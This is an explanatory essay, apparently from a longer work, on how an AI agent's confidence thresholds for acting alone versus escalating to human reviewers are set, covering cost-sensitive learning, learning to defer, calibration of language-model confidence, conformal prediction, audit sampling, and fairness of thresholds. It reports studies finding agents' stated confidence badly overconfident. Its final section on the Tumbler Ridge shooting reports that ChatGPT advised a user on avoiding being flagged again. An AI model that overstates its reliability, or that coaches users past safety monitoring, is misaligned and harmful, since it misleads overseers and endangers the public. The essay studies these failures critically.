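The costs can also differ from case to case. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve card payments. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, and approving a genuine one earns 2% of it. Refusing a genuine payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 15% and a $1,000 payment when it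 is above about 4%, so it can be right to refuse a large payment that is almost certainly genuine.

Elkan warns that people easily write down contradictory costs because they measure them from different starting points. Suppose a flagged claim goes to a reviewer who is never wrong and charges $5, and an undetected fraud costs $20. A false alarm costs $5. A miss costs only $15 more than a correct flag, because the correct flag also requires the $5 review. The agent should therefore flag a claim when the probability of fraud is above 5/(5 + 15), or 0.25. This matches the earlier formula, which says that with a perfect reviewer, the agent should pay a $20 claim when it is at least 75% sure the claim is legitimate. Someone who enters the full $20 for a miss gets a threshold of 0.20 and reviews too many claims.

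### Cases that are hard for people too

The least realistic assumption in the calculation so far is that the reviewer has a 2% chance of error on every claim. The agent escalates the claims it finds difficult, perhaps because the receipt is illegible or the customer's story makes no sense, and a person may find many of them difficult too.

Suppose reviewers are wrong about 2% of all claims but 20% of those with illegible receipts, and the agent is 85% sure that a $200 claim with an illegible receipt is valid. If the threshold is based on the 2% average, the agent must be 95.5% sure to pay without review, so it sends the claim to a reviewer. The 20% rate is the relevant one, and it lowers the threshold to 77.5%, so the agent should pay. Paying has an expected cost of $30, compared with $45 for a review once reviewer errors are included, so using the overall average loses an expected $15 on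 this claim.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) uses a medical example to show why a system should consider the reviewer's accuracy as well as its own before passing on a case. A model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, learns that it is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment, and passes possible cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, patients would be better off with the model's uncertain answer.

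Other cases may be hard for the model but easy for a person with better information, such as a reviewer who can phone the courier or a doctor who can order another test. The model should escalate these cases even when it is fairly confident. A system that uses a single figure for human error will therefore escalate some cases that people can't help with and keep others that they would easily get right.

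### Learning when to defer

Madras and colleagues proposed "learning to defer", in which a system learns which cases to hand over by considering the person's record as well as its own. They showed mathematically that this gives the same result as the older reject option if the person does equally well on every case, for example by always being right. Because real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate, they tested the method on partly artificial data with simulated decision-makers, some accurate, some biased and some inconsistent. In these simulations, it made the whole system more accurate and less biased.

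The method also affects fairness. If reviewers are biased against a group of customers, a less biased model should escalate fewer of that group's claims. Those customers might then get less human attention but more accurate decisions.

In Mozannar and Sontag's precise version of the comparison, if all errors cost the same and asking is free, the system should defer whenever the person is at least as likely as the model to be right about the case. Applying this rule to the refund formula means replacing the average h with the reviewer's chance of error on the claim at hand. Mozannar and Sontag also allow for an extra cost of asking, which may vary from case to case. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) writes the cost of deferring as a multiple of the expert's error plus a fixed charge, which has the same form as hL + r.

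To learn such a rule, the system needs past cases with both the correct answer and the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the model's list of possible answers. Training always rewards the model for choosing the correct answer, and also rewards it for choosing "defer" on cases that the expert got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, each answer's score approaches its probability of being correct divided by 1 + a, where a is the expert's chance of being right, and the score for "defer" approaches a/(1 + a). If the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being correct and the expert has a 90% chance, the best answer scores 0.7/1.9 (about 0.37) and "defer" scores 0.9/1.9 (about 0.47), so the expert gets the case.

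A simpler method is to train the model on its own, estimate its confidence and the expert's separately, and compare them. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the model is too simple to handle every kind of case, because a model trained alone is fitted to all cases at once and may do well on none. If the model is trained together with the deferral rule, it can specialize in cases the expert finds hard and leave the rest to her.

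That specialisation can make the agent dependent on the shop's reviewers. If they are excellent on furniture claims, the agent may never learn to handle those claims, and it will need the same reviewers or equally good replacements for as long as it runs. Training the agent would also require many old claims for which the shop knows both what the reviewer decided and what she should have decided, and few shops keep such records. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) tries to reduce how often experts must supply answers during training, and its results suggest that a system can learn to defer well from substantially fewer answers.

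### Several experts with limited time

When several experts are available, the system has to choose whether to ask and whom to ask. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) describes the standard version of this problem for numerical predictions, such as estimating a price. Each expert has a consultation fee, and the system picks the option with the lowest total of average squared error plus fee. Its own prediction is one of the options and has no fee.

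If one expert is the best at most tasks, this rule sends her most of the work, even if it is more than she can do. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) therefore assigns cases jointly, with limits on how many each expert can take, and tests the method on fraud detection with simulated experts. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) covers a system that starts with no information about who is good at what and has to learn it while assigning work within each agent's limits.

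The threshold should also fall when experts are busy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model backed by experts with a queue of cases. The model should answer alone when its chance of being right is at least 1 − M/c, where c is the cost of a wrong answer and M is the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra waiting it is expected to cause for other cases. If a wrong answer costs $200 and M is $5, the threshold is 0.975. If a long queue raises M to $25, the threshold falls to 0.875. The formula has no h because the paper assumes that experts are always right, so using it probably leads to too many reviews when experts make mistakes.

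They also address a problem that the simpler formula ignores. The system learns whether the model was right only when an expert reviews the case. If a few lucky results make the model look reliable at some level of confidence, the system stops sending those cases to experts and gets no evidence to correct the error. To prevent this, their algorithm deliberately underestimates the model's accuracy, so it sends more cases to experts at first and fewer as evidence comes in. In their tests on medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts finished each case before the next arrived, but it was essential when experts fell behind.

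Similarly, the manager won't learn how many of the refunds that the agent pays by itself are wrong unless she also sends reviewers a random sample of them.

### Where average costs mislead

As L grows, r/L shrinks towards zero and the threshold approaches 1 − h. If reviewers are wrong 2% of the time, the threshold never rises above 0.98. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it should delete an old database, and a mistake would destroy all the shop's customer records. Under the formula, the agent should delete the database however much the records are worth, because a reviewer would be wrong more often than the agent.

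The formula also offers too few options. It treats a review as replacing the agent's judgement with a person's, but the shop could require both to agree. If their errors were independent, they would both approve a wrong deletion only 0.02% of the time (1% of 2%). The shop could also make a backup first, which would lower L. Horvitz similarly advised doing less when unsure. For example, if LookOut couldn't determine which day a meeting was on, it showed the user the whole week.

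A deeper problem is that an average is a good guide only if the shop survives long enough for its gains and losses to even out. Suppose the shop is worth $400,000 and each of 10,000 actions has a 1 in 100,000 chance of bankrupting it. The average loss is $4 per action, so even a perfect review isn't worth its $5 cost. Skipping every review saves the shop $50,000 but leaves it with about a 9.5% chance of bankruptcy. Many owners would refuse that trade, even though it comes out ahead on average.

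One defence of the formula is that L should be higher, because bankruptcy is worse for the owner than losing $400,000 on paper. Horvitz's version allows this, since it uses utilities instead of dollars. But the most important number in the calculation then becomes a judgement about how bad ruin is, which the shop can't get from its accounts. The formula also needs correcting for irreversible actions, because it counts only the harm from delay. Waiting is useful when new information might arrive before the shop does something it can't undo.

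Errors that occur together cause a different problem. Suppose the agent pays 1,000 claims of $200 each and is 97% sure of every one. On average, 30 payments will be wrong and the shop will lose $6,000. If the errors are independent, the number of wrong payments will nearly always be between about 20 and 40. But if the 3% doubt comes entirely from what one policy clause means, there is a 97% chance that every payment is right and a 3% chance that all of them are wrong, which would cost $200,000. The average loss and the threshold are the same in both cases, but in the second the manager could settle the question by having someone read the clause before the agent pays anybody. The agent and the reviewer can also be wrong about the same claims, for instance if the reviewer relies on a summary in which the agent left something out. Requiring both to agree then protects the shop much less than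 multiplying their error rates suggests.

Finally, the manager may not know the costs. Ling and Sheng note that research in this field usually assumes the costs are given. *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (Elkan, 2001) describes Elkan's work with Zadrozny on estimating each case's cost, as well as its probability, from data. That can work for the amount of a fraudulent payment, but a customer's lost trust is much harder to estimate, and people may reasonably disagree about how much it matters.

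The manager can still use a range for the cost. If she thinks a wrong refund costs between $150 and $400, her threshold should be between about 0.947 and 0.968. The agent can pay claims when its confidence is above that range and escalate them when it is below, even before anyone agrees on the exact cost.

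## Can a system's stated confidence be trusted?

The manager calculated her 95.5% threshold for $200 claims correctly, but it works only if the system's confidence scores are accurate. Suppose that 1,000 of these claims get a score of 97% and only 900 of them are valid. The shop pays them all without review, expecting 30 wrong payments, and makes 100. It loses an average of $20 per claim, while a review would have cost $9, so it ends up $11,000 worse off than if reviewers had checked every claim.

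### Calibration and ranking

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Nobody can check this on a single claim, so the manager needs a batch of claims whose right answers she knows. She groups them by the agent's confidence and works out what share of each group the agent got right:

| Average confidence | Claims | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 600 | 90% | 7 points |
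| 85% | 300 | 80% | 5 points |
| 60% | 100 | 70% | 10 points |

A reliability diagram plots the share right against the confidence. The points for a calibrated system lie on the diagonal, and the points for an overconfident one fall below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to the average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each group:

ECE = 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.067

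The result depends somewhat on how the manager chooses the groups, and it can hide problems at the scores she cares about. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports nearly equal ECEs for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.12, 0.12 and 0.13). But at the highest confidence level, where she would normally set a threshold, their errors were 0.008, 0.12 and 0.05.

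Calibration is also different from ranking right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. An agent that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% on every claim is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, and the manager can't use its confidence to choose which claims to review. Another agent might report 99% whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong. Its calibration is poor, but the manager would catch every error by reviewing the claims scored below 98.5%. The manager can use past cases to correct poor calibration, but they can't fix a score that ranks badly, because it lacks the information needed to tell right claims from wrong ones.

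### Getting a number out of a language model

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each. Developers can combine the probabilities of an answer's tokens into a confidence score. This takes almost no extra computation, but companies that sell access to a model often keep the probabilities hidden. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reports that the probabilities track correctness well on structured tasks such as multiple choice, but much less well in free text.

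In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that neural networks had become more accurate but less well calibrated. Their remedy was temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. If "pay" scores four points more than "refuse", its probability is 98%, but with T = 2.5 it falls to 83%. Developers choose T using examples with known answers.

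Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a proposed answer and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on this task. Versions further trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5, which makes the probabilities less extreme, largely fixed this on three tests.

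Most users today ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, which works with any model. Another method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers match. If 17 out of 20 runs end in "pay", the confidence is 85%. This costs twenty times as much, and a model that always misreads the same clause will give the same wrong answer every time, for a confidence of 100%. Developers can also train a separate scorer on old runs with known outcomes. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes one that uses an agent's whole run, including how uncertain its early steps were, but the finished runs it learns from are expensive to collect.

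It is hard to say whether a model's stated confidence or its token probabilities are better calibrated, because the result can depend on how the token probabilities are measured. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared the two methods for five open models on four sets of questions. They kept the answers fixed and changed only the text that came before each answer when they read its token probabilities. This reversed which method was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

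### How well current models do

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them nearly unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The models gave an answer to each question and a probability that it was right. Each model's Brier score is the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random and stating 25% each time scores 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question.

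The benchmark's main finding is that the most accurate model isn't the best calibrated. The evidence for this is weak among the top models, because the most accurate one, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, ties with Opus 4.6 to three decimal places. Five models did worse than honest guessing, which is better evidence that a capable model can have useless confidence scores.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models as agents that answer questions from a folder of invented financial documents. When the folder held only the relevant documents, all 123 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers had a stated confidence of 90 or more. Their average confidence was 98.5, but 83% were right. A threshold of 90 would have escalated none of the errors. Fable 5's stated confidence was much more accurate. Its answers in the same range had an average confidence of 94.5, and 95% were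 right.

This preprint comes from one company and tests each model on only 41 questions, asked three times each. Its grader marked some correct answers wrong because they gave a date or an amount in an unexpected format, so GPT-5.6 Sol's real gap is probably smaller. Faulty marking also inflated the measured calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Correcting the mistakes lowered it from 45 to 36 points for GPT-5.2 and from 40 to 32 for Opus 4.6, according to *HLE-Verified* (2026). The remaining error is far too large to set a threshold that takes a model's stated confidence at face value.

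*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models make judgements that fit their stated confidence better than those of earlier generations. But a model can be consistent in this way and still be overconfident.

### Agents on long tasks

An agent can take dozens of steps before anyone knows whether it has succeeded. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 difficult software repairs. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each repair and estimated the chance that it worked.

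| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The estimates barely separated good repairs from bad ones, which is a bigger problem than their overconfidence. Fitting a curve from estimates to outcomes cut the expected calibration error (ECE) for GPT-5.2-Codex to 0.01. But with so little separation, the corrected scores would mostly be near 35%, and a threshold would escalate nearly everything or nearly nothing. Telling the second agent to look for bugs reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Opus 4.5. This may also have improved how well Opus's estimates ranked repairs, but 100 tasks are too few to be sure.

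Ranking can be much better than this. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five open-weight models on web research and expert exam questions. The confidence that agents gave with their final answer had an average AUROC of 0.85, but it was badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.34, and more than half of the failed runs ended with a confidence of 80% or higher. The tasks may explain the difference from the software repairs, because an agent that has found a web page confirming its answer has better grounds for confidence than one that has read plausible code.

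None of the measures that Li and colleagues tried had an average AUROC above 0.60 halfway through a run. Average confidence at that point was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. The agents often switched to a different line of search, so their early confidence was about a path they later dropped. On command-line tasks, where early actions leave lasting changes, the halfway AUROC was 0.66 to 0.78. For web research, restarting after a doubtful final answer worked better than interrupting the agent midway.

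Making each step reliable doesn't solve the problem, because the success rate for the whole task also depends on whether errors fall in the same runs. Suppose a task has ten steps, each is right 97% of the time, and any error ruins the task. The agent completes 74% of tasks if the errors are independent, 97% if they always fall in the same runs, and only 70% if no two fall in the same run. Calibrated confidence in each step therefore isn't enough to give a calibrated estimate for the task, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. In their tests on four models, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

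Training can make a system's stated confidence more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for confidence that matched the eventual outcome of its run, and its expected calibration error (ECE) in a text-based household game fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. But in a related experiment on recorded runs, the step number and the length of the output predicted success at least as well as the trained confidence in two of three environments. Anyone who buys a confidence score should check that it predicts success better than the number of steps does.

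### Setting the threshold from past cases

The manager doesn't have to assume the agent's stated confidence is accurate. She can sort old claims from the most to the least confident and count the errors as she goes down the list. Suppose there are 4 errors in the top 400 of 1,000 claims, 21 in the top 700 and 80 in all. This gives her three points on a risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate among the cases a system keeps against the share it keeps. The error rate is 1% at 40% coverage, 3% at 70% and 8% at 100%. If she can accept 3%, she sets the threshold at the score of the 700th claim, whether that score is 80% or 99.2%.

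The curve describes old claims, and she wants a promise about new ones. Conformal prediction provides one. In the version called split conformal, she would do the following:

1. Take 999 old claims that nobody used to train the agent and whose right answers she knows.
2. Note the probability that the agent gave to the right answer on each.
3. Sort these probabilities from high to low and find the 950th. Suppose it is 0.12.
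4. For each new claim, keep every answer to which the agent gives a probability of at least 0.12.
5. If only "pay" or only "refuse" is left, let the agent act on it. If both are left, escalate.

The answers she keeps will include the right one at least 95% of the time. If the new claim comes from the same source as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order, so it has a 95% chance of being in the first 950. This holds even if the agent's probabilities are badly calibrated, but bad probabilities lead to more escalations. The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new claims together would not change their statistics.

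The 95% covers all claims, including the escalated ones, where she can't go wrong because she kept both answers, so the error rate on the claims the agent decides can exceed 5%. If 200 of 1,000 new claims are escalated and 50 go wrong, all 50 are among the 800 that the agent decided, an error rate of 6.25%. The 95% is also an average, so the agent could do better than that on lamps and much worse on sofas. If claims pass through several models in turn, checking each stage separately doesn't automatically control the risk of the whole chain. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) describes this as an open question.

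### A judge that can abstain

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, controlled the error among only the cases a system keeps, which is closer to what the manager wants. Their systems judge which of two texts people would prefer. A cheap model judges first, and if its confidence is below its threshold, the pair goes to a stronger model. If the strongest model isn't confident enough either, the system abstains.

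The researchers set the thresholds using about 500 pairs that people had already judged. Starting from a very high threshold, they counted how often the model disagreed with people on the pairs where its confidence was above the threshold, and calculated how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be. They then lowered the threshold step by step and stopped before this upper limit passed the target. The limit matters because the disagreement rate in a small sample can be lower than the true rate. With 10 disagreements in 200 pairs, the observed rate is 5%, but the 90% upper limit is about 7.6%, so this threshold would fail a 5% target.

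To get better confidence scores, they also prompted each model five times with different examples of human judgements, to simulate five annotators, and averaged the probabilities. On one test, this cut GPT-4 Turbo's expected calibration error (ECE) from about 0.22 to 0.095.

| | Summaries | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Target agreement with people | 90% | 85% |
| Share of pairs judged | 55.7% | 63.2% |
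| Trials that met the target | 90.8% | 91.0% |
| Trials that met it when GPT-4's confidence was taken at face value | 42.0% | 0.1% |

The method guarantees, with at least 90% probability, that the judgements the system keeps will agree with people at the target rate. About one calibration in ten can miss that rate, and its owner won't know that it has. People still have to judge 44% of the summary pairs. The models are old, but the method doesn't depend on which ones it uses. Human annotators also agreed with each other less on the pairs of chatbot answers where the system abstained, so those cases were partly matters of taste. A person can decide them, but other people may well disagree with her.

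### When a threshold goes stale

A threshold that worked in spring can fail in autumn because the shop has started selling sofas or because fraudsters have learned which stories the agent accepts. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, after training to improve its calibration, a model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.7 points on the kinds of question it had trained on and 18.2 on others. The figures before training were 17.6 and 30.5, so the other questions may have been harder, but a manager whose claims get harder has the same problem.

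When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, the average confidence of Fable 5's answers in its top confidence range barely changed, from 94.5 to 93.5, but the share that were correct fell from 95% to 89%. The drop was only a few answers, so it may be due to chance. Some changes do no harm. When Jung and colleagues set their thresholds using answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another, the system still met its target in more than 90% of trials.

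The shop can also make a threshold unreliable by changing the agent's prompt. When Kim and Kang changed the prompt surrounding the same answers, the average token score rose from 0.149 to 0.732. A manager who uses token scores should therefore recalibrate whenever somebody edits the agent's instructions, as well as when the model, the policy or the mix of claims changes.

### Checking the claims nobody escalated

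Recalibrating requires recent claims with known right answers, but reviewers see only the escalated ones. Suppose the agent decides 9,000 claims alone in a month and escalates 1,000, and reviewers reject its recommendation on 150 of those. The manager knows that the agent was wrong on 15% of the claims it was least confident about, but she knows almost nothing about its accuracy on the other 9,000. Complaints won't help her much, because customers rarely complain about money they shouldn't have received.

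This is the selective-labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are observed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) traces its formal statement in machine learning to two papers from 2017. Medical researchers identified a version of it earlier. If only patients who look ill get the definitive test, estimates of doctors' diagnostic accuracy can be badly wrong. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) calls this verification bias and traces it to work from 1983.

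Statistical corrections exist, but they need assumptions that a threshold tends to break. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact answers only if outcomes are missing at random given the recorded information, and every kind of case has some chance of being observed. If no claim above the threshold goes to a reviewer, that chance is zero for those claims. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that if people choose cases using unrecorded information, the data needed for a correction is missing.

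Reviewing a random sample of the agent's decisions avoids these assumptions. If 300 sampled claims contain no errors, the manager can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. She can sample expensive claims more heavily, as long as she corrects for it when estimating the overall rate. For example, if she audits 2% of 8,000 cheap claims and finds 4 errors, and 20% of 1,000 expensive claims and finds 20, each error found among the cheap claims represents about 50 errors and each one among the expensive claims about 5. She should therefore expect about 300 errors in the 9,000 claims, or 3.3%. Dividing the 24 errors by the 360 audits would give 6.7%, twice the correct estimate.

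At $5 a review, these 360 audits cost $1,800. Auditors make mistakes too. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time and auditors misjudge 2% of claims, the audit will show an error rate of about 3%, and most of those apparent errors will be the auditors' mistakes. A second person should check each disagreement before the manager counts it against the agent.

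## Who decides which errors matter more?

An audit can measure how often the manager's fraud detector is wrong, but not how much it matters to accuse an honest customer compared with letting a fraud through. She has to decide that herself, and any threshold she picks implies a relative weight for the two errors.

### Reading a threshold backwards

The flagging rule sets the threshold at C_FA/(C_FA + C_M), from the costs of a false alarm and a miss. The rule also works in reverse. Someone who flags every case above a threshold of q is treating the two errors as if

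C_M / C_FA = (1 − q) / q

Acting at a 1% chance of harm treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Acting at 10% treats a miss as 9 times as bad, and waiting until 90% treats a false alarm as 9 times as bad as a miss.

The person who set the threshold may not agree with the trade-off between errors that it implies. A manager might set the threshold for flagging claims at 10% only because her reviewers can't handle more. The right trade-off also depends on what happens after a flag. A mistaken flag does little harm if it sends a conversation to a trained reviewer, but a lot if it sends police to somebody's door. The same company can sensibly use a 1% threshold for the first and a much higher one for the second.

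People who disagree about the exchange rate can sometimes still agree on a system. In *Decision Curve Analysis* (2006), Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a way to compare medical prediction models across a range of rates. They count the harms a rule catches and subtract its false alarms, each weighted by q/(1 − q). The result is the rule's net benefit. Suppose 50 of the shop's 1,000 claims are fraudulent, and the manager is choosing between a strict detector and a loose one:

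| Rule | Frauds caught | False alarms | Net benefit at q = 5% | Net benefit at q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict detector | 30 | 20 | 28.9 | 25 |
| Loose detector | 45 | 200 | 34.5 | −5 |
| Flag everything | 50 | 950 | 0 | −187.5 |

The loose detector catches 15 more frauds but raises 180 more false alarms, so it is better only if a missed fraud is more than 12 times as bad as a false alarm. If one owner thinks a missed fraud is 15 times as bad and another thinks it is 40 times as bad, they can still agree to use the loose detector. A decision curve plots the net benefit of each rule against q, so people can see where their disagreement would change the choice.

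### The argument from inductive risk

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments when they accept a hypothesis, contrary to the common view that values matter only when other people use the findings. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the risk of such mistakes inductive risk.

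Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, instead of accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to people who know the stakes. One finding can feed into many decisions, and a mistake is often worse in some than in others. For example, a batch of vaccine might be pure enough for laboratory animals but not for children.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and must have judged the evidence for that hypothesis to be good enough. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief isn't the same as accepting a hypothesis about that degree. Jeffrey seems right, because a person can be 90% sure of rain without first deciding how sure she is.

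Heather Douglas raised a more difficult objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Scientists make many uncertain choices before they have a probability to report, and these choices affect the data they use to calculate it. One of her examples is research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver at different times disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours risks making dioxins look more dangerous than they are, while leaving them out risks making dioxins look safer.

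Gregor Betz defended something like Jeffrey's position in 2013, arguing that scientists can hedge their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them. A toxicologist could report one estimate with the borderline slides and one without. That works for a few choices, but after dozens of them the range of estimates may be too wide to guide anybody. Douglas holds in her later work that values can affect how much evidence a scientist demands but can't count as evidence, so her view doesn't let scientists believe whatever they like.

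### Values inside the score

In many AI systems, as in Jeffrey's division of labour, a model produces a score and a person sets the threshold. This lets the shop change its threshold for fraud without retraining the detector, and lets two shops with different priorities use the same detector. A model that returns only a verdict, such as "violates the policy", has in effect applied a threshold that its user can't see or adjust.

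But Douglas's objection also applies to the score. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The developers had trained it to predict medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so at the same score, Black patients were sicker. The researchers calculated that fixing this would raise the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital could not have fixed the problem by moving its threshold, because the score predicted costs instead of need.

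Defining a category also involves choices. A company that wants to detect "violent content" has to decide whether that includes a horror story or a teenager's revenge fantasy. If its labellers mark every such story as dangerous, the model will learn to give such fiction a high score, and the person who sets the threshold will see only the score, not the labelling choice behind it.

Jeffrey's reply also works only if people have some reason to trust the probability. The shop can check its scores against audited claims, but mass shootings are so rare that no company can collect enough cases to find out whether an estimated 2% chance of an attack is accurate. Someone judging a threatening conversation often has to estimate the probability while deciding what to do about it, which makes the two hard to separate.

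### One threshold, unequal errors

A single threshold can also treat groups differently, even if the score is equally accurate for both. Suppose the shop's detector is perfectly calibrated in two districts and gives every claim a score of either 20% or 2%, and the manager flags everything above 5%.

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with a score of 20% | 300 | 50 |
| Claims with a score of 2% | 700 | 950 |
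| Honest claims flagged | 240 of 926 (26%) | 40 of 971 (4%) |
| Frauds missed | 14 of 74 (19%) | 19 of 29 (66%) |

One flagged claim in five is fraudulent in each district, so a flag means the same thing in both. But the shop is about six times as likely to suspect an honest customer if she lives in Northside.

The same conflict lay behind a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores how likely US defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who didn't reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. The company that sold it replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both sides had a point. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) and Chouldechova (2017) showed that if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score can't both mean the same risk in each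 group and produce equal error rates.

The manager could stop flagging claims with a 20% chance of fraud in Northside. Her threshold there would then be above 20%, so she would be treating a missed fraud as less than 4 times as bad as a false alarm. In Southside, where her threshold is 5%, she treats it as 19 times as bad. Any policy she chooses will leave somebody worse off, and she has to explain it to them.

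Sometimes the score is less accurate for one group. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found that models trained on widely used labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to classify a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English. The remedy is better labels, because changing the threshold would leave the bad labels in place.

### Tumbler Ridge

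OpenAI faced a much more serious version of the manager's choice in June 2025, when its automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, described what followed in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Human reviewers considered whether the account broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but didn't contact the police, because it hadn't identified "credible and imminent planning".

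OpenAI staff had disagreed about whether to alert the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Van Rootselaar had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided not to. A spokeswoman later said that a referral would have required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

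On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed five children and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. At least 25 other people were wounded.

OpenAI learned that she had a second account only after the police named her. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), which draws on parts of her chat history, reports that she used the account to discuss guns and mass shootings, and that ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid being flagged again. In October the FBI arrested an alleged accomplice who had exchanged messages with her daily on another platform. The alleged accomplice has pleaded not guilty.

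The referral test required a threat to be both credible and imminent, and imminence has little to do with probability. Suppose a reviewer in June had known for certain that Van Rootselaar would attack a school the following February. The threat would have been credible but not imminent, so on a literal reading the company still wouldn't have told the police. Requiring imminence limits intrusions on privacy to cases where there is no time to try anything gentler, and US law similarly lets communications companies hand over private messages in emergencies that can't wait. But OpenAI's gentler step was to close the account, and she carried on with another one.

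O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company will consider the risk imminent, and experts on mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the June account. O'Leary's letter says the work with experts began "several months ago", but the company didn't answer when Global News asked when the changes took effect (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*). If they took effect before the attack, rechecking old cases that had nearly met the test might have turned up her account in time. A company that lowers a threshold should recheck the cases that fell just below the old one.

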